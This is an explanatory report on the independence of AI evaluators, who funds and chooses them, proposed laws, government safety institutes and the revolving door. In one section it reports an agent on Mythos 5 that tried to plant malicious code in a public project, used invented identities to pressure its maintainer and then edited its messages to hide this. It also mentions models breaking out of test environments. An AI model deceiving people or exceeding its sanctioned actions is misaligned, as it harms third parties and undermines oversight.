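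An evaluator that worked for nothing would still face all of these.

### Pollution, bonds and company accounts

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change this system for a random selection of factories, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Of 473 factories, 233 entered the new system and 240 carried on as before. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

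1. The researchers assigned each factory its auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers went back and repeated a random fifth of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for soot and dust, but the researchers measured the pollution themselves and found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they too were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties.

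The trial convinced Gujarat's regulator to adopt random assignment in 2015. But because the four changes were made together, the trial can't show whether choice, payment or rechecking mattered most. Rechecking is also easier for a chimney than for an AI model. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later, whereas two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model was hiding what it could do.

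Bond ratings give a better test of the effect of payment alone. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged the companies. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose to match.

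The same arrangement was in place when the agencies rated the mortgage securities behind the crisis of 2007–2009. Of those that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were later downgraded, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. This was partly because nearly everyone's forecasts of house prices were wrong. Hadfield and Clark (2026) add in *Regulatory Markets* that the law had deliberately shielded the agencies from liability for their errors and that no government body formally oversaw them.

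Financial auditing shows that an evaluator with many clients can still be compromised by its dependence on one. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. That was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose Enron. But the partner in charge and his Houston office depended on it, and they approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Andersen collapsed in 2002. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a public body to inspect auditors. It also moved the hiring decision to independent members of the company's board, though the company still pays the auditor.

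Not all auditors give in to their clients, though. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found in 2002 that auditors who earned more in consulting fees were no less likely to warn that a client might go bankrupt. They suggested that the fear of lawsuits and a ruined reputation outweighed the fees. AI evaluators have less to fear from either, since few of them have been sued and a bad test may not be discovered for years, if ever.

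### METR's money and its ties to Anthropic

The best-known AI evaluator, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is a California non-profit that avoids the payment problem by relying on donations. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which suggests that an evaluator can grow quite large this way. However, it has accepted free computing for its research and non-public access to models from developers.

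David Sacks and other critics say that METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some of the ties are easy to confirm. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, was also one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, the main grant-making organisation of the Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the center. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, both previously worked at OpenAI.

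The 2022 grants are about 2% of what METR raised in half of 2026, and they went to its parent organisation, so they can't explain much about its conduct now. But METR's funding policy has a gap, because it covers AI companies and their executives but not investors in a company such as Anthropic. A ban on money from anyone with a large stake in a developer would answer Sacks better, but it would cost METR some donations, because rich people who worry about AI have often invested in it.

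If these ties had softened METR's judgement, we would expect it to treat Anthropic more gently than OpenAI, but there are only a few cases to compare. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and published their findings. METR is now investigating cases in which Anthropic's models broke out of test environments into other organisations' systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. The incidents differ in scale, so a milder report on Anthropic wouldn't by itself prove favouritism.

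METR has also reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. It agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning. METR (2025) listed the non-public evidence that Anthropic had supplied, which consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. If Anthropic had run twenty tests and mentioned only ten, a reviewer relying on this evidence would have had trouble finding out.

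METR has been fairly frank about such limits. It had run informal pilots with the leading developers, on terms they could change, but people had begun to assume that it officially oversaw the developers and would raise the alarm if anything were badly wrong. It published its clarification partly to correct that assumption. Because METR refuses the developers' money, they can't threaten to cut off its income, but they can still shut it out, and without access to frontier models it would have little to offer its donors.

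### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give evaluators the same access as employees, which was meant to solve the problem of the missing tests. Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Embedded evaluators would observe models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

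Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for embedded evaluation for now, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). The two companies also each "expect" to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That investment isn't a fee, and the announcement doesn't bind either company to make it. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

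On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They asked that evaluators:

- not belong to a frontier developer or answer to one;
- have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers;
- accept no payment that depends on what they find.

Accenture appears to fail the test on commercial business. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture set up a joint business group to persuade companies to use Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

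Anthropic uses a different test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, asks that evaluators hold no equity in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture passes the financial part comfortably. Even if the whole of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the Enron audit went wrong at a similar percentage. A harsh report on Claude would also damage a product that Accenture's consultants are recommending to their own clients, which is probably a stronger reason for tact than the fee. (Accenture was once Arthur Andersen's consulting arm, and had separated from it before Enron failed.)

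The arrangement with METR looks better on paper. In mid-October Anthropic began giving a METR team nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment staff, and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six people, that they received company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. METR was expected to cover its own costs. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and was talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

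OpenAI had made less progress. Altman matched Amodei's promise in September, and in October the company said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. It had just dismissed three employees, accusing them of breaking its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, embedded evaluators learn a good deal from employees who are willing to talk. Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to, and rules on funding would not fix that.

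### What the bills and laws would require

So far, each developer has picked its own evaluators and has been free to stop working with them. Legislators have proposed several ways to make outside checks compulsory or give them legal weight. The table covers two duties in the FRONTIER Act as introduced and the 2025 versions of two California bills, neither of which became law that year.

| Scheme | Who licenses the evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | What follows a bad finding |
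|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit of large developers | Nobody | The developer | The developer, but payment can't depend on the result | The developer publishes a redacted report; breaking its own framework can cost up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, verification of the largest developers | The Commerce Department | The developer, from among licensed bodies | Not stated; presumably the developer | The developer must answer within 14 days; an imminent catastrophic risk goes to the commerce secretary |
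| SB 813, California | The state attorney general | The developer, if it wants a certificate | Presumably the developer | No certificate, and so no extra protection in lawsuits |
| AB 1405, California | A state agency enrols auditors and takes complaints about them | The audited company | The audited company | Depends on whichever law required the audit |

Illinois has gone further than California by enacting SB 315, which requires developers to have yearly audits starting in 2028. Because the duty falls on the developer, the developer will ordinarily hire and pay the auditor, as with the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit. Nobody will know how strict the Illinois auditors are until their first reports come out.

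AB 1405, the mildest of these proposals, would have created a register to help the public identify auditors and report misconduct, without changing who hired them. SB 813 would have made certification voluntary and rewarded developers for obtaining it. A company certified by a licensed private body would have had more protection against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Developers would therefore have had a strong incentive to choose the certifier that charged the least.

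The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has by far the most detailed rules. The yearly auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework can still pass. The developer may restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises.

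The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework itself is adequate. To get a licence, the organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and report where its money comes from. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest within 180 days after the law passes.

Several provisions address the controls that developers have today. The verifier decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It sends each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold it back or edit it first. The verifier must also describe any limits on what it could see. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.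 A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved proves inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

The bill is weaker when a verifier finds a problem that doesn't threaten an imminent catastrophe. The developer has to explain what it will do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier gives an opinion on that explanation. The bill doesn't fine a developer merely for rejecting the advice, though Commerce could require corrections by regulation.

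The developer also picks its own verifier, a choice that Gujarat took away from its factories, and may replace it as often as it likes. The ban on payment by results covers the yearly audit but not verification, although Commerce could add one. The verifier would be immune from most lawsuits over a disaster caused by a model it had assessed. Lawsuits over a death or serious injury would be allowed only for willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without immunity, few organisations might take the job, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But immunity also removes the fear of lawsuits, one of the two fears that DeFond and his colleagues thought kept financial auditors honest, and it is uncomfortably like the protection that the credit-rating agencies enjoyed. Commerce's supervision would have to make up for the loss of that fear.

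### Competing private regulators

The idea behind licensed verifiers comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They first published it in 2019, before Anthropic existed. In what they call a regulatory market, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, each free to choose its own way of achieving that result. Companies must hire one of them, and can switch. These regulators would have more power than the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, because they could impose requirements on their clients and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines.

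Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and convenience rather than on how strict they are, since any regulator that misses the government's target loses its licence. They also think competition can check capture, because a regulator has a motive to expose a rival that wins clients by cheating, and the government gets information from several independent sources instead of relying on the industry. The government would also have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators rather than 1,000 companies. Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, makes a similar case for competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

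Hadfield and Clark accept the danger that companies will shop for the easiest regulator. They cite the rating agencies as a warning, along with the US aviation regulator's underfunded oversight of Boeing before two crashes of its 737 MAX. To counter it, they argue that governments must be willing to revoke licences.

The small number of frontier AI developers is also a problem. Hadfield and Clark say that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI. If six developers fell into the FRONTIER Act's top tier and three verifiers shared them equally, each verifier would have two clients. Losing one would cut its income by half, twice the share lost in the example with four clients. Verifiers could sell their services in other countries or to smaller developers, but the largest companies would still be their most valuable customers.

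The government could reduce this dependence by paying the verifiers itself, though the way it pays matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of a regulatory market to compare two schemes. Under a "bounty", the government pays a private regulator only for catching a company behaving unsafely. Under "vigilant" payment, the government always pays unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour.

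Suppose, using invented figures, that careful testing costs a regulator $1 million per company and the government pays $2 million. Companies see how careful the regulator is before they decide how to behave, so they act safely if it is careful and take risks if it isn't.

| Regulator | Profit under a bounty | Profit under vigilant payment |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $1 million loss (there is nobody to catch) | $1 million gain |
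| Careless | 0 | 0 (the government finds what it missed) |

Under the bounty, regulators earn less when they succeed, so carelessness is more profitable. Vigilant payment makes care profitable, but only if the government can find out what careless regulators missed, which Bova and colleagues stress requires strong monitoring by the government itself. Their simulations also have 50 regulators and 50 companies, a much more crowded market than frontier AI is likely to have.

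The rarer a harm is, the harder it is to find out what a regulator missed. Suppose a strict verifier's clients have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lax verifier's clients have a 1% chance. Over ten years, the strict verifier would have about a 98% chance of a clean record, and the lax one about 90%. The government would usually see two clean records, even though the lax verifier's clients are five times as likely to cause a catastrophe in any year. A government can license car regulators by counting accidents, but here it has to judge the verifiers' methods. For the risk of biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark propose a panel of experts to do this, and the FRONTIER Act lets Commerce convene such panels and order a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings. Either way, the government needs people who can recognise a bad test, and developers and verifiers want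 to hire the same people.

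## Government AI safety institutes and the revolving door

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that employs people who have worked at AI companies to test frontier models. Neither institute is a regulator, so companies have less to gain by capturing it. But ministers and legislators learn about frontier models partly from the institutes' findings. If an institute softened its findings, or never saw the most worrying models, policy could go wrong even if no one lobbied policymakers.

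| | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Names | AI Safety Institute from November 2023; present name since February 2025 | US AI Safety Institute until June 2025; by November 2026 officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Power to demand a model or block a release | None | None |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million, with a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million |
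| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, by its own count | Small; no permanent director since July 2026 |
| Agreements | Voluntary, with the main developers | Voluntary, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Access | Before release, sometimes with the developer's safety filters off | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, described the terms of access in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

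### The American centre

When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025, his new instructions included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI also became industry's main point of contact with the federal government on AI testing, and it renegotiated the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024. It therefore both tests the companies and helps to defend them abroad. Carpenter and Moss would hesitate to call this capture, because an elected administration did it openly. Still, a tester that helps a company against European rules may find it harder to write a damaging report on that company.

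The centre has very little money for the job. Its budget averages $2.5 million a quarter, less than the $3.64 million that OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

The American centre, CAISI, has also become less open about its work. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly published their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026, NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that CAISI had published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but revealed little about how it tests. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The administration hasn't explained the silence, which would equally suit an American developer whose model had done badly and an administration that wanted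 no bad news about American AI.

The White House has more obvious influence over CAISI than any company does. In April 2026 the centre's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, the White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST has filled in since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear the centre might now alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

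The administration isn't lenient with every developer. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models. This is hard to reconcile with capture by Anthropic, and fits better with a government that favours some developers and opposes others. A testing centre that depended on such a government might be lenient with the developers the government favours. Nobody has produced evidence that a company got CAISI to suppress a result, but a company on good terms with the White House wouldn't need to influence the testers directly.

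### Access that others can withdraw

AISI has more money and publishes more consistently, but it can test only what companies agree to show it. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's expertise, but they remain free to decline.

This dependence affected AISI in September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for a restricted group of partners and didn't give the institute access. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

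Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had reviewed them. According to a senior US official cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report, the administration wanted to secure American systems first and claimed to have applied the same policy to every new frontier model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the US government had already reviewed it or the policy had exceptions.

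The dispute lasted only a few weeks. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, so it isn't clear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan admitted a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

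A company's home government can therefore withdraw AISI's access, as the company itself can. The American government can also pressure developers without legal power to do so. In spring 2026 it asked Anthropic not to offer an earlier Mythos model more widely, and Dean Ball, the critic of central AI regulators, called the result an "informal, highly improvised licensing regime" in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. A developer that wants to stay on good terms with Washington may not feel free to refuse CAISI, though it can refuse AISI with little consequence.

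Even then, refusing has drawbacks. The developer loses some of the best outside testers, who charge it nothing, and it may have to answer awkward questions. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missing Mythos 5.1 in a letter to a parliamentary committee, and journalists reported it. A developer can avoid this publicity by agreeing to a test but restricting the model version or the testing time, since few people outside the institute would notice. METR has also faced such limits.

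### What AISI published anyway

In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published embarrassing results that we would expect it to keep quiet if it were protecting its access. Its *Incident Report* describes an ordinary cyber test that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in late July. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

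In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

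| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The figures make Mythos 5 look much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

If Anthropic had refused access before July, AISI would have recorded two actions in one run. If OpenAI had refused as well, AISI would have had 44 uneventful runs, and ministers would have seen the same clean result as if the models had been safe. AISI couldn't have bought the access instead, because it had tested both models in configurations that the companies don't sell. But the software maintainer would not have been attacked, since the attack happened only because AISI ran the test. The public would also still have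 learned that such behaviour was possible, because Anthropic had just admitted that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

The report is good evidence against capture, but less strong than it first appears. Secrecy would have been difficult because AISI had to warn GitHub and the people its agents had contacted. The accident was also AISI's own. It had given the agents open internet access, had not monitored the test live, and in some runs had misconfigured the task so that it appeared to the agents to have no fair solution. A finding that embarrassed only the developer would have been a better test of AISI's independence.

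Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI about a month after the incident. The White House's request is a simpler explanation than retaliation, though the timing could suggest otherwise. OpenAI, which the report also embarrassed, still gave AISI its next flagship model.

AISI has since delivered another unwelcome message. In late November its directors warned in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. This warning is a weaker test of AISI's independence, because Dario Amodei has been issuing similar ones.

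The British government has other reasons to keep the developers happy. In February 2025, on the day it renamed AISI and dropped bias and free speech from its work, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. In October 2026 it set aside £165 million for a new programme on biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits and model access to the programme, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Credits cost the companies less than their face value, and the money doesn't go to AISI. But ministers who have accepted a gift that could exceed their own budget for the programme might be slower to back AISI's testers in a dispute with the donors.

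techUK, a trade association for technology companies, had asked the government for more AISI funding and welcomed the extra £120 million. OpenAI has likewise asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money. An industry that had captured its testers might well do this, but so might one that wanted competent testers or hoped that a good voluntary scheme would make a law seem unnecessary.

### Two theories of the revolving door

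The revolving door is the movement of people, in both directions, between a regulator and the companies it oversees. Most people with the skills to test frontier models have worked for a developer, or could. Most research on the revolving door concerns officials who leave, and two theories make opposite predictions about their behaviour.

Suppose a tester earns $150,000 at a government institute and has a 20% chance of getting a job at a developer that pays $500,000. She finds a flaw that would delay a launch if published. If companies avoid people who have caused them trouble, publishing might halve her chance of an offer, which would lower her expected pay by 10% of the $350,000 difference, or $35,000 a year. But if companies want people who are good at the work, finding a flaw that everyone else missed might raise her chance to 30% and increase her expected pay by the same amount.

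Economists have looked for both effects in fields with better records than AI testing. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) studies examiners at the US patent office, many of whom later join the law firms that file patent applications. Examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The patents also received fewer citations than usual, which suggests the examiners had lowered their standards.

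Evidence on lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, mostly fits the second theory. Ed deHaan and three colleagues traced the careers of 336 of its lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007 (*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, 2015). They measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the case named the chief executive. Cases tended to end more harshly when the lawyers later joined firms that defend clients against the commission, though the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Better lawyers may both win more cases and get better job offers, so the study doesn't prove that the prospect of a job made anyone tougher.

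David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied a large sample of online CVs from American bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They found that more regulators left for banks when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if officials were trading leniency for jobs. The economists think that regulators learn how complicated rules work and then sell that knowledge, which is worth most when the rules are being enforced. This creates a different risk, because an official who profits from complexity has little reason to write simple rules. The study compares worker flows across states and over time, so it can't show how any individual behaved.

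A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few outsiders check, and a firm that benefits knows which examiner to reward. The commission's lawyers do much of their work in open court, where any future employer can see how good they are. AISI's testers resemble the lawyers more as long as the institute publishes its results. CAISI's testers probably became more like the examiners when CAISI stopped publishing its results, since only the developer and a few officials now see the quality of their work. Publishing test results may therefore improve the testers' incentives as well as inform the public.

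AI also has far fewer employers than patent law, so a tester who offends one frontier developer loses her chance at a sizeable share of the best-paid jobs in her field, while a patent examiner who offends one law firm can still apply to hundreds of others.

### Who has moved

The revolving door wasn't among the six channels of influence that Wei and colleagues' interviewees named most often. The interviews took place in early 2024, when the two institutes were months old and hardly anyone had left them. Official and company announcements now document several moves. The table also uses MeriTalk as a source for Burns, and Birhane and colleagues for the French minister Cédric O.

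| Person | Move | Rule or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI and Google DeepMind to AISI, where he became chief scientist | UK civil servants must declare interests that could conflict with their work |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI to AISI, where she became chief technology officer | As above |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center, to head of AI safety at the American institute, 2024 | Left the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors |
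| Collin Burns | Anthropic to director of CAISI, April 2026 | Removed within days |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the American institute to Anthropic, 2025 | US law bars former officials for life from representing an employer to the government on specific matters they handled |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the US National Security Agency to OpenAI's board, 2024 | Two-year ban on lobbying the Defense Department, for retired generals of his rank |
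| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister to adviser at Microsoft and Anthropic, 2025 | No lobbying of the UK government for two years after leaving office |
| Cédric O | French digital minister to adviser and shareholder at Mistral, 2023 | France's ethics authority restricted his dealings with former government colleagues for three years |

Former EU officials fall under separate rules. For two years after leaving, they must clear any new job with their old institution, and senior officials generally may not lobby former colleagues for the first year. O's case came under French rules because he had been a national minister.

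Two of these moves look especially awkward. Sunak founded AISI as prime minister, and Kelly announced the American institute's first testing agreements, including one with Anthropic. Both then joined Anthropic, Kelly within a few weeks of leaving government and Sunak 15 months after losing office. To test the leniency theory, we would look for signs that either of them favoured Anthropic while in office. Kelly's institute made the same kind of agreement with OpenAI on the same day and helped publish test results for both companies' models. Her work at Anthropic, on uses of AI in fields such as health and education, is far removed from lobbying her former colleagues. Her case raises a fair question about motive, but her record in office doesn't show favouritism.

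A different worry about people moving into government is that they will bring their old company's outlook with them or feel loyal to it. Irving and Leung both came from OpenAI, yet AISI has reported misbehaviour by OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. A single report can't settle the matter, but the critics have offered less evidence for their view.

### Shares in the companies

An official's investments create a more direct conflict of interest than her job prospects, because she already owns them and may never get the job. If she owns $2 million of a developer's shares and a bad test result would cut their price by 2%, publishing it would cost her $40,000.

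US law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, unless they get a waiver. The exemption for small holdings in listed companies doesn't cover shares in private companies, which include OpenAI and Anthropic until they list. Former employees of those companies often hold shares that they can't easily sell, so the rule most restricts the people the institutes most want to hire.

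Ian Hogarth, the investor whom Sunak chose to lead the taskforce that became Britain's AISI, had put money into AI companies, including Anthropic. He agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies building foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as Claude.

David Sacks, who has accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own profit, kept many of his investments when he went to the White House to advise on AI. He received ethics waivers on the ground that his remaining interests were too small to affect his judgement. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict and pointed to the holdings he had sold. Many of the 449 were probably software companies that merely use AI, so the count overstates his stake in frontier developers. But nearly every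 company that uses AI had an interest in the light regulation he favoured. Critics who judge METR by its donors' investments should apply the same standard to Sacks.

### The cost of closing the door

A government could avoid most of these conflicts by refusing to hire from developers and barring its testers from joining them later. But it would then struggle to find testers, because few people have worked on frontier models anywhere else.

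A ban on leaving for industry would also make public service much more expensive for those who take it up. Suppose a researcher who could earn $600,000 at a developer works at an institute for $200,000. Over two years, she gives up $800,000 in pay. If the government then bars her from the industry for two more years, and she earns the same $200,000 at a university, her loss doubles to $1.6 million. Some people would still come, but the institute would probably lose those with the best offers elsewhere. The length and scope of cooling-off rules, which delay such moves without forbidding them, therefore matter a great deal.

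The removal of Burns gives some idea of what a stricter approach might look like. Burns, who had recently worked at a frontier developer, lasted less than a week as director of CAISI, the centre that tests America's most powerful models. The next director had managed research programmes at the Energy Department and stayed for three months. The acting director is a former engineering dean who also has to run all of NIST. CAISI has therefore had three directors since April 2026, and Burns is the only one known to have come from a company that builds such models. This does not prove that Burns would have done better, and the White House seems to have objected to Anthropic in particular rather than to industry experience in general.

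## Evidence for and against capture so far

Good pay and open publication may protect a testing institute from capture, but we can't tell from them whether capture has already happened there or elsewhere in AI policy. Two research teams have looked for it across the field, one by interviewing experts and the other by reviewing news coverage.

### What experts said in early 2024

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024. Two were current or former congressional staffers, five were researchers, and ten worked at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in the United States, the EU and Britain. The interviewers promised anonymity, showed the experts a table of ways companies influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI.

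| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and remedies policymakers consider. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. Other experts said companies present their voluntary safety policies as the natural starting point for a law, or keep attention on chatbots and away from police and military uses of AI.

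Agenda-setting is such a broad category that it was likely to score highly. It is also hard to check, because the best evidence would be a policy that was never proposed. Wei and colleagues also say that agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

One interviewee gave a more concrete example. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to work on public policy at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. If the two events were connected, Microsoft gained a second seat at a meeting, but this doesn't show that it influenced any rules.

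Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy, but many worried about its influence. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while lawmakers are still debating the rules. At the time of the interviews, nobody was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU, so the experts could say little about whether enforcement would be weak. One feared it would be, because officials had let technology companies break older rules, such as those against racial targeting in housing advertisements, for up to ten years.

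Leaving out developers' employees kept company spokesmen out of the sample, but it also excluded the people who know what the companies intended.

### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, drawn partly from the histories of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Of the articles, 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from the researchers' own collection.

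The two samples gave very different results for lobbying, which appeared in 40% of the researchers' own articles (ten of 25) but only 3% of the Reuters articles (about two of 75). All 25 articles in the first sample contained at least one mechanism, as expected, because the researchers had chosen the collection for its coverage of regulation and capture. The Reuters sample is better evidence, and 64 of its 75 articles contained at least one mechanism.

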